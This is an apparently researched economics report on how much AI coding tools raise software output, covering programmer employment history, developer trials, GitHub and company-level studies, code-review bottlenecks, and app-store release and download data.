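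These forecasts were partly right. Spreadsheets, the database language SQL and report builders let office workers do things that had once required a programmer. Berenson writes that Microsoft Access caused problems for IT departments because staff built their own applications with it and spread them across whole organisations. At one point, he and his colleagues at Microsoft concluded that Excel spreadsheets held more data than all the world's databases. So much simple work probably moved from programmers to users. But the forecasters didn't foresee how much other work would turn up, and the number of programmers kept rising.

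### Counting programmers, and what to call them

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, puts the number of American coders at 80,000 in 1965 and 500,000 in 1995, and the number of developers today at 2.5 million. These figures imply growth of 6.3% a year over the first thirty years and 5.5% a year over the next thirty. DeLong gives no source for them, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

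The 1995 figure is unreliable even as a rough estimate. US statisticians count "computer programmers", who write code to somebody else's design, separately from "software developers", who also work out what the program should do. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* compares full-time employees in the two occupations, using the government's Current Population Survey, which asks households about their work.

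| Occupation | 2000 | 2019 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer programmers | about 700,000 | 425,000 | −275,000 |
| Software developers | about 700,000 | 1,710,000 | +1,010,000 |
| Both | about 1,400,000 | 2,135,000 | +735,000 |

The 500,000 "coders" of 1995 are very unlikely to have included developers, since the two occupations already had 1.4 million people in 2000. DeLong's fivefold increase therefore seems to compare one occupation at the start with two at the end. Together the two grew by about 53% between 2000 and 2019, or 2.2% a year, which is much slower than in the popular version of the story.

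The table also puts a limit on how much of the change could be relabelling. Suppose that every one of the 275,000 missing programmers simply got a new job title. This would explain the whole decline in programmers but only 27% of the increase in developers, and the other 735,000 jobs would still be new. (Some of those might be relabelled too, if the people in them used to have a third title, such as systems analyst.)

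A new title often came with different work. DeLong describes a programmer in 1995 as receiving a fairly clear specification, turning it into code on awkward machines and having little to do with it after release. A developer in 2025 assembles a product largely from existing services, keeps it running and responds when it breaks. If a company gave its programmers these extra duties, they would have moved from one row of the table to the other without anyone being hired or dismissed.

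Offshoring would affect the occupation counts in the same way as automation. A company can send a finished specification to a cheaper team abroad about as easily as it can feed it to a better tool, and in both cases the US loses a programmer while the developer who wrote the specification stays. The counts therefore don't show how many of the 275,000 jobs went overseas, but they do show that programmers, whose job was narrower, were more vulnerable than developers.

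Later figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The government counted about 1.7 million developers and 121,200 programmers in 2024, and Fortune reported that the programmer count was the lowest since 1980. But that count comes from a different series than the 2019 figure of 425,000, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate the decline. DeLong puts the number of programmers in 2025 at 250,000, about twice the government's 2024 count.

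### Who gained from FORTRAN

IBM supplied FORTRAN with its computers at no separate charge, but it had other ways to profit. In 1954 it told customers that a computer with FORTRAN would do almost twice as much useful work, since debugging would no longer take half its time. A customer could respond by renting fewer computers, but General Motors found more work for its computer. IBM also expected each future computer to come with a similar system, so that customers could move their programs to a new model cheaply. This made the next IBM computer easier to sell. Backus's managers paid for his growing team for years without asking him to justify the cost in a formal budget, and he believed the economic need for FORTRAN was one reason.

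IBM couldn't keep this advantage to itself. By 1960 other manufacturers had started writing FORTRAN compilers, according to an article quoted in the forum thread *Anecdotal Fortran*, and by 1964 the American Standards Association had a common definition of the language. Customers could move programs written in standard FORTRAN to a competitor's computers with much less rewriting. Nobody knows how many more computers IBM rented out because of FORTRAN, or how many customers it later lost this way.

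Customers gained from FORTRAN. A programming job that used to cost General Motors $10,000 would have cost about $4,000 with it, although the company soon spent much of the savings on bigger programs. Almost none of this gain would have appeared in software revenue figures, because FORTRAN had no separate price.

In 1969, IBM began to price software separately. Until then, anyone selling a compiler for an IBM computer had to compete with one that customers got at no extra charge. Separate pricing gave independent software companies a better chance, and more of the value of software could now be recorded as sales. Part of the rise in software revenue after 1969 therefore reflects the new way of charging rather than gains from better programming tools.

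### Computers got cheaper too

In 1958 there were 66 IBM 704 computers with FORTRAN, and each could do about 10,000 arithmetic steps per second. A phone can now do billions. As computers became cheaper, companies automated payrolls, then bookings and eventually nearly everything else, and they needed programmers to write the software. The number of programmers would probably have grown even if everyone had kept using assembly language.

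Backus himself came to doubt that languages had improved programming much. *Anecdotal Fortran* quotes him as writing in 1977 that "few languages make programming sufficiently cheaper or more reliable". If he was right, the largest saving came from the first step away from machine code, and better languages contributed less to the growth in jobs over the following decades than is usually assumed.

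But some programs probably would not have been written without compilers. In 1958, researchers at IBM were writing a FORTRAN program to prove geometry theorems. They expected it to take 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements, which would compile into about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people writing such programs felt the task would be virtually impossible in machine code.

Neither argument settles what compilers did to the number of jobs. With cheap computers but no compilers, each program would have needed more programmers, but many programs would have been too expensive to write at all. The elasticity of demand determines which effect would have been larger, and it can't be inferred from total employment. The repeated failure of forecasts since 1959 is also weak evidence, because they all failed during the same long fall in the price of computing, which makes them closer to one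 observation than to five or six. AI may also be a different kind of tool from a compiler.

General Motors in 1957 comes closest to a fair test because its laboratory had the same model of computer before and after FORTRAN arrived. The workload then grew much faster than Ryckman thought it would have without FORTRAN. But he measured the computer's workload, and he doesn't say whether the laboratory later employed more or fewer than its 15 to 20 programmers.

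## How much faster is code written with AI, and how much of it is released?

Early FORTRAN users wrote about a seventh as many lines as they would have in assembly language, but the total cost of a typical job at General Motors fell by only 60%. Gains from AI coding tools shrink much more between writing the code and finishing the product.

### Trials with individual developers

Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous third company ran the first large trials. They gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, to randomly chosen developers and compared them with colleagues who had to wait for access. Across all 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks. The trials were messy. At Microsoft, few people used Copilot at first, and soon after more started, the company gave it to the comparison group too.

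In an experiment in early 2025, by contrast, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked the developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The confidence interval for the slowdown, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39%.

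METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In February 2026 METR judged these results unreliable because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long a task took. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls the figures "only very weak evidence"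 of the speed-up's size.

An experiment like this requires developers who will work without AI for a while, and such developers are getting hard to find. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from records of what developers did at work.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used such records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They identified Copilot users from Microsoft's internal data, and users of other tools from traces in public projects, such as a CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Claude Code. They took the first trace of a tool as the date a developer adopted it.

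People often try a new tool just as they are getting busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools, but who had opened a pull request at the same point in the previous year and had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before it. They went back a year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They compared each pair over 30 weeks, a method economists call a matched event study. Commits were 259% higher in the first week with an agent as people experimented, so the researchers rely on weeks 21 to 30.

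| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
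| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

On commits, autocomplete adds about 40%, agents that work alongside the developer bring the total to 140%, and agents that work alone bring it to 180%. But developers work on only 50% more projects and publish only 30% more releases. (Agents that work alone have no figure for releases because they can't publish one themselves.)

The totals are less reliable than the separate columns because the researchers didn't follow anyone through all three generations. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the second group already used autocomplete, the effects should arguably multiply, which would give about 230% more commits and 33% more releases.

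The percentages also give every developer the same weight, however little code they write. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The equal weighting makes a big difference here, because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from agents working alongside them and the most active quarter gained 62%. For the most active quarter, the three generations add up to about 90% more commits, half the headline figure. An employer with full-time developers should probably expect a gain closer to 90%.

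The release figure may be too low because it leaves out developers who published their first release with an agent's help. The researchers needed a starting point to calculate a percentage change, so they excluded everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. Only about 12% of the agent adopters remained.

### Were the adopters simply busier?

Developers may adopt new products as they enter a busy period, which would make any product seem to raise output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues tested their method on two products that contain no AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription with extra features) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Both seemed to raise output at first. After 21 to 30 weeks, GitHub Pro had no clear effect, and Docker users were making 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of agents. Even if the whole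 Docker effect came from busy periods, agents would still account for an increase of 86%.

The same test gives weaker support for the effect on releases. Docker users published 12% more releases, compared with 10% more for autocomplete users and 20% more for agent users. Busy spells could explain at most 12%, because Docker itself may well help people release software. Subtracting the full 12% would leave 8% for agents and nothing for autocomplete. Results also vary by tool, with Claude Code users publishing 29% more releases but estimates for Codex and Copilot's agent close to zero. Agents clearly raise commits a lot, but the 30% figure for releases could easily be too high.

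The timing is consistent with the tools causing the gains. Among early Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early Copilot users, whose model stayed the same throughout the period, show no such jump. Totals for all of GitHub are also consistent with an effect. From early 2025, merged pull requests rose well above their earlier trend, and new projects rose less. But in the app stores the researchers also examined, people didn't use new apps any more than before.

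### Why unlimited code adds so little

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose the amount of code reaching a stage is multiplied by *A* while people's effort there stays the same. The output of the stage is then multiplied by

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1 ÷ *ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

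Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming code. If *θ* is 0.5, one percent more code raises output by about half a percent at first. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more code can make up for too little effort, or more effort for too little code. When *σ* is 0, every pull request needs a fixed amount of review, and extra pull requests are useless. When *σ* is 1 or more, enough extra code can make up for any shortage of effort.

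The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 and means that code and human effort are strong complements, each worth much less without the other. In a single stage with equal weights, 2.8 times as much code (the 180% gain in commits) raises output by 24%. Raising 2.8 to the power −3 gives 0.046, the average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24. If the amount of code were unlimited, the first term would vanish and output would rise by only 26%, since 0.5 to the power −1/3 is 1.26.

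| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 2.8 times the code | Gain from unlimited code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | no limit |

Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but the researchers estimate *θ* at 0.75, which raises the ceiling for one stage to 59%. A line of code has to pass through five stages to become part of a release, and each stage reduces the gain. If we start from autocomplete's 228% gain in lines and apply the formula five times, we get gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

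The same calculation gives 9.5% more releases with unlimited lines of code, against 9.1% with autocomplete. In this model, autocomplete, a tool from 2022, had already provided nearly all the possible gain from writing code faster. Agents did better, with 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. They expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards release as the tools improve.

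The researchers chose two numbers to match five data points, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks, and they call the exercise suggestive. The bigger problem is that they hold human effort fixed at every stage. A developer might spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on review, testing and release. If writing code took none of her time, she could spend all 40 hours on the other work and finish twice as much, even with an elasticity of zero. The 26% ceiling therefore applies only if people don't move their time from one stage to another.

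Demirer advises managers to change the schedules. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer would start with smaller teams and then move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Smaller teams needn't mean a smaller staff, since a company could retrain its own developers for this work, hire new people, or keep everyone and run more teams.

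### Inside 718 companies

Most professional developers work on private code, but the GitHub study covers only public projects. Demirer and colleagues checked how much this leaves out. In November 2025, their method identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agents, but it captured 73% of those people's use.

Chen and Stratton used company data from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 300 million events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026, including commits, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, an issue tracker. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. This allows a difference-in-differences comparison between companies that had just adopted a tool and companies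 that hadn't yet. The comparison would be misleading if companies with big plans for growth also rushed their approvals, but the researchers think the delays had little to do with growth.

After a company adopted assistants (autocomplete and chat tools), lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the gain in commits was statistically significant. After it adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three gains were significant.

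These gains are far smaller than those on GitHub. Chen and Stratton count everybody at a company from the day it adopts a tool, including people who rarely use it, while Demirer and colleagues count individuals who chose to use one. A company that buys a tool for its whole staff should expect a gain closer to 30% than to 1,600%.

Chen and Stratton measure finished work by counting resolved Jira issues (tasks whose code has gone live) and resolved epics (whole features or projects). Both rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of more than 12%, but a smaller gain could still be useful. If the invented company with 100 developers became 10% more productive, it could make the same software with nine fewer people and save $1.8 million a year before tool costs.

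If companies had started to put more work into each issue, the issue count would understate the gain. To check for this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change.

Jellyfish offered other explanations when it presented an earlier version of the results. Developers may spend the time they save on extra tests or tidying up old code. Many companies also keep AI away from their most important features and use it for maintenance, where mistakes do less harm. Both explanations seem plausible, and a count of finished features would miss much of the benefit.

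### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton mostly blame code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, review time rose by 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

The reviewers may have had too much to read, or the code may have been worse. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that the pull requests were no bigger than before and takes this as a sign of poor drafts. (The magazine labels its articles as AI-generated.) It adds that some companies may have introduced stricter approval rules after outages. Some queues also form because too few people can approve code. On one project, a single senior engineer had to approve everything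 and looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week.

If reviews take longer because the drafts are poor, agents can even reduce output. The reviewers in the first section's example cleared 40 pull requests a week. If each one takes 49% longer to check, they can clear only 27, however many the agents produce. The measured review times may include days when nobody was working on the pull request, so the actual loss of capacity is probably smaller.

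Companies can deal with the review queue by reading less of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers up to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

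The researchers attribute only part of this to each developer's own use of AI. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, but the researchers think those methods miss part of an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects it was 12%, which could be due to chance. A company that relies on an old product might therefore gain much less than a start-up.

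Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though they had a reason to, since the company was counting pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

But the number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. By the end, humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. The company got past the review bottleneck by letting almost a third of its pull requests through without human review. In the formula for reviewed work, this raises output only if the automatic checks are good enough to replace the missing hours of human review.

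*The End of Code Review (2026)* argues that agents can find faults, enforce a common style and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can, and that compulsory human review slows everything down while giving only an appearance of safety. It is a position paper that relies on earlier studies of what agents can do and includes no new test.

Adding an AI reviewer while keeping the human one doesn't seem to help much. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which four researchers with Microsoft affiliations interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it just as hard to keep up with pull requests as those who didn't. This may be because people with the longest queues are the most likely to try AI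 review, and a survey can't distinguish that explanation from the tool not working. The developers rated measures taken before a reviewer opens the pull request as the most helpful. Some developers now submit code they haven't read, so persuading them to read it first would be an easy place to start.

### Jobs at the companies that adopted agents

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after companies adopted either kind of tool. They counted all employees using LinkedIn profiles and engineers using activity on Jellyfish. For agents, they can rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in the number of engineers.

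Finished work rose by at most 12%. A 12% gain would let a company produce as much as before with 11% fewer developers, and the data can't rule out a fall of that size because it is within the margin of error. The data do rule out a 23% fall, which is the reduction a company with steady sales could make if a 30% gain in code produced a 30% gain in finished software.

The tighter limit on total employment also leaves open whether companies cut engineering jobs. If engineers make up a quarter of the staff, a 2.9% fall in total employment could mean a fall of nearly 12% in engineers. The results would look much the same whether the companies had turned their whole gain into smaller engineering teams or cut nobody. Many had also had agents for only a short time by March 2026, and a company that leaves positions unfilled shrinks slowly.

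### What the counts leave out

None of these studies directly measures whether the software got better. Demirer et al. could infer quality only from ratings and downloads. Releases that fix an agent's mistakes count the same as releases that add features, so the gain in useful software would be smaller than 30%. At the company with the target, bug fixes per developer grew by 160% and new features by 110%, but He et al. couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones from AI code. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, though they can only undo mistakes that somebody has noticed.

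Release counts can also understate how much work is released. If the hotel-booking company publishes one update a month, the count will stay at 12 a year even if each update contains twice as many features. Chen and Stratton's count of issues is less affected by this problem because they checked whether the tasks had grown. Their finding that finished work rose by at most 12% is therefore harder to dismiss than the 30% figure from GitHub, at least for ordinary companies up to March 2026.

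Agents have improved since then, and people have begun to rely on them more. Researchers disagree about how much the gains depend on better models. Demirer et al. found that gains jumped when Opus 4.5 was released. He et al. found that AI users gained no more than coworkers without AI after any of three model releases, and that gains rose with experience instead. Their comparison is shaky because by the last release only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI.

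Chen and Stratton published a new version on 14 November 2026, with data up to August covering 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. Woodruff (2026) argued in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. He read the new version the next day and writes that it supports this claim but corrects another of his.

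## Are more new products reaching users?

Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished work at 718 companies, but many new products now come from people working alone. Researchers can use app-store data to track these products after release.

### A long decline, then a sudden rise

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell for most of a decade, then rose in 2025 and early 2026. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app releases, downloads and sales, put the number at about 890,000 in 2016 and 420,000 in 2022, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). The technology news site The Information, also citing Sensor Tower, reports nearly 600,000 new apps in 2025, up 30%, and 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier.

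Sensor Tower estimates that about 560,000 new apps came out in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. Subtracting the first quarter leaves roughly 324,000 for the second, so growth was still speeding up in the spring. At the first-half pace, 2026 would end with about 1.1 million new apps, well above Sensor Tower's figure for 2016.

Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower, shows the same pattern with somewhat different numbers.

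| Year | New apps, Sensor Tower | New apps, Appfigures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | about 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2022 | about 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |

(The Sensor Tower figure for 2024 is calculated from its growth rates.) Much of the gap for 2025 may exist because Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* came out on 5 December, before the year ended. If its count stopped that day, the same pace for the rest of the month would bring the total to 600,000 and growth for the year to 34%, instead of the 24% Appfigures gives.

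That can't explain the gap for 2016, but a difference in how the two firms treat deleted apps might. A firm that counts only the apps still in the store will miss many of the older ones. Figures from a single firm can also vary. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* uses Sensor Tower data that put growth at 24% in 2025 and 60% in December alone. For early 2026 the two firms nearly agree. Appfigures reported 80% growth on Apple devices in the first quarter, according to ChannelNews' *AI Fuels Surge In App Creation As Mobile Ecosystem Expands Rapidly*.

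AI coding tools are the obvious explanation for the rise, but probably not the only one. Appfigures also credits TikTok, where small developers have learned to find an audience without paying for ads, and subscriptions, which can give a small app a steady income. But the timing points to AI. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* notes that the surge in late 2025 coincided with the release of Opus 4.5, and Demirer and colleagues saw commits jump after the same release. MacStories, which reviews apps, also says it is receiving more apps from both experienced developers and newcomers.

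### Downloads have barely grown

Downloads haven't grown as fast as the number of new apps. Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads grew 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2% in the first half of 2026. That 2% comes to about 345 million extra downloads, while the store gained about 280,000 more new apps than in the same months of 2025. If every extra download had gone to one of the extra apps, those apps would have averaged about 1,200 downloads each. They may have averaged more by taking downloads from other developers' older apps.

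The second half of 2026 looks similar so far. In the third quarter, app store downloads worldwide rose 0.1% to 37.6 billion and spending inside apps rose 4.4% to $45 billion, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*.

Spending on apps other than games rose by 14.6% in the second quarter, while spending on games fell by 4.5% (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *App Store-Umsätze*). Generative AI apps are the main source of the growth. Their revenue doubled in the third quarter, and ChatGPT became the highest-earning app in the world. These figures show that people are paying for AI, but not whether they are paying for what others build with it.

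These totals also combine old and new subscribers, so they can't show how many people pay for apps launched in the past year. They leave out advertising too. Eric Seufert, an analyst quoted by The Star, thinks many of the new apps may carry ads because in-app purchases are more complicated to set up.

### Four marketplaces

Demirer and colleagues separated new apps from old ones by tracking the apps that launched each month in four marketplaces. They took repeated snapshots of each store, because a current list would miss apps that have since disappeared. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. They then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months.

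| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total use in first three months | Share of new apps with a tiny audience, during 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | roughly stable | 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 in 2026 | roughly stable | small rise (under 100 downloads) |
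| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in 2026 | falling, as it was before | 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | no acceleration | no data | no data |

The increases differ a lot between platforms. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling since mid-2020, when it was over 120,000 a month, so the recent rise is only a partial recovery. New Chrome extensions began to increase in 2024, before coding agents were usable. Extensions are simple programs, and the researchers suggest autocomplete may already have been enough to help. The researchers think SourceForge's developers use AI less, but people may also be losing interest in an old site.

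Total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the three marketplaces with data. Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet produced a wave of hits or many small successes, since either would have raised the total. They also reject the possibility that the new apps suit people better without raising total use, because more of these apps fail to reach even a tiny audience. An example of a better fit would be a runner switching from a general fitness app to one for marathon training.

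That last step is weaker than the others, since the share of failures can rise without the number of successes falling. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number of such apps would stay the same if total releases grew by 50%. Releases in December 2025 were up by about 60%, so slightly more apps probably reached ten ratings than a year before. On Chrome, the share of new extensions with at least ten downloads fell from 82% to 69%, so 19% more releases would have kept their number the same. Some users may well have found a better extension than they had, though ten downloads is a very low threshold.

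Ratings are also an imperfect measure of use, because most people never rate an app. And the figures don't measure how much an app is worth to its users.

### Mobile games and money

*Is the era of mobile AI slop games here*, by the games consultancy Naavik, found that 77% more mobile games came out between December 2025 and February 2026 than in the previous period, but the number that earned over $20,000 in March 2026 rose by only 14%. A new game's chance of earning that much therefore fell by about 36%. If the usual number of games did as well as before, the additional ones were only about a fifth as likely to earn over $20,000.

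The comparison isn't quite fair, because Naavik used March revenue for both groups, and by then the older games had had more time to gain or lose players. Naavik also counted the iPhone and Android versions of a game separately, so some successful games appear twice.

The jump in releases was so large that Naavik asked Sensor Tower to check the data. Sensor Tower found no error and attributed the increase to the holiday season, general growth, and new AI and entertainment apps. Part of the rise on Android is also a recovery from an earlier drop. In late 2023, Google began requiring business verification for some developers and a test with at least 20 people, soon reduced to 12, for new personal accounts. By mid-2024, releases of Android games had halved.

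Most of the growth came from newcomers, meaning publishers without another game in the previous 12 months. In the year to February 2026, the number of newcomers on Android grew by 82%, compared with 17% for established publishers. On Apple devices, the number of newcomers grew by 21%, while the number of established publishers fell by 7%. The new games were mostly simple, such as board games and puzzles.

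PC games show no such surge. Releases on Steam, the main PC game store, have grown almost linearly since 2022, even though about 11% of all its titles now disclose some use of AI. Naavik suggests that PC players' hostility towards AI may be one reason. Existing developers seem to have added AI to their workflows, without many new developers entering the market.

Few new mobile games reached a large audience. Of the 190,000 released in 2025, only 2,500 (1.3%) passed 500,000 downloads in their first year, according to the games news site PocketGamer.biz (2026). The true share may be slightly higher, because games from late 2025 hadn't been out for a full year when the figures were published in August 2026.

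### Why most new apps find few users

Some of the low use is to be expected when software gets cheaper to make. In Bessen's model of demand, a lower price makes more projects worth doing, and the added projects are less valuable than the earlier ones. An app for a small audience may be worth building if it takes a week but not if it takes six months.

The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before he built two with AI. He spent seven weeks building an app to read all his news in one place and getting it ready for the App Store. It has made about $500 from 1,300 downloads. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and has made about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads. The second app is a success by App Store standards, but its revenue would cover less than a week's pay and other costs for a developer at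 the invented company.

The new apps may also be worse than the old ones. If AI helps with the code but not with testing, design or finding out what users want, more unfinished products will reach the stores. Writers at MacStories received far more apps to review than before, but the mix of good and bad ones hardly changed. However, developers who write to a review site have probably put more work into their apps than most, and MacStories acknowledges that it may see somewhat fewer of the worst apps.

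Even good apps have to compete for people's time. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) cites an average of about 30 apps opened per smartphone user each month. The App Store had over 800,000 publishers and about 38 billion downloads in 2025, or about 47,500 downloads per publisher. But the top 1% of publishers received 70% of the downloads, so the rest averaged about 14,400 each. If the number of publishers doubled while total downloads and the top 1%'s share stayed the same, that average would fall to about 7,200, even if the apps were as good as before.

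Limited attention can't be the full explanation, because people still adopt a product they badly want. ChatGPT overtook TikTok in revenue in a quarter when total downloads hardly grew. But few developers have a product as useful or as famous, and a small developer may never find out whether people would have liked its app. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish weak products from good ones that nobody discovers. An app store could test for the difference by showing a random selection of new apps to more users and measuring how many keep them.

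A third possibility is that new apps take time to succeed. The marketplace study ends in early 2026, barely a year after coding agents arrived, and a developer may need several rounds of feedback to make an app people want. This explanation is now a little less convincing, because total downloads were still flat in the third quarter of 2026, when apps from the autumn of 2025 had been out for about a year. But successful new apps could have displaced older ones without changing the total.

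Some developers aren't trying to find users. If someone makes an app to track her own plants and publishes it for two friends, the app has done what she wanted, but in the data it looks the same as a company's failed product. Nobody knows how many of the new apps are like this. Apple reviews each app before release, which takes the developer some effort, so most purely personal tools probably never reach the store.

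### Products that app stores miss

Web services don't need an app store, and many of their makers announce them on Product Hunt, a website where people present new technology products and vote on them. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches there. Annual launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and were nearly twice the 2022 level by 2025. The rise started when ChatGPT was new and coding agents were still experimental. By 2025, launches by people working alone had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

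Most of these products seem to be one-off attempts. Among those launched by one person, the share with an update posted on the site within a year fell from 4.9% to 3%. This is the closest thing to data on survival, but it is a poor measure because a maker can improve a product for years without posting about it. If the number of solo launches doubled over the same period, the number with an update would still have risen by about a fifth.

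Teams' share of the ten highest-ranked products each day rose from 50% to 53%, even though their share of all launches fell. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI makes it easier to launch a product but not to make an excellent one. However, the ranking has only ten places a day, so it can't show whether there are more excellent products than before.

Improvements to existing products are harder to count. If the hotel-booking company adds bill-splitting to its app, the feature doesn't show up in counts of new apps. MacStories reports, without giving numbers, that experienced developers are updating their apps faster. These updates could matter more than the new apps, because a useful feature in an established app reaches all of its existing users at once.

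Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) says that more than 40 of the top 100 apps offered AI features in 2025, and that billings for these apps grew faster than for the others. These figures measure demand for AI features, not whether AI coding brings more products to users. A company can sell an AI feature that people wrote by hand, or use agents to write a product that contains no AI.

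Most business software is missing as well, and outsiders can't see how many features companies receive or use. Software that companies write for themselves is even less visible. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Some of these tools may have many users inside a company, but the survey didn't measure whether they worked, and some may never have been finished.

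## Do companies that adopt AI earn more?

Most new apps earn little, but many companies that use AI coding tools don't sell apps. Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't isn't enough to show whether AI raises revenue, because larger and more productive companies are more likely to adopt it. Three business researchers avoided this problem by running an experiment.

### An experiment with 515 startups

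*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports on 515 startups from around the world that took part in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. The median team had four people (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). A little over half of the startups had launched a product, and about a third had revenue (Buteau, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*).

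Every startup got a weekly three-hour technical class, which included "vibe-coding" (building software by describing it to an AI), and about $25,000 in credits for AI models and tools. The researchers randomised only the content of one further hour a week. In that hour, 260 startups heard standard advice for founders, such as how to define a target customer and test an idea. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

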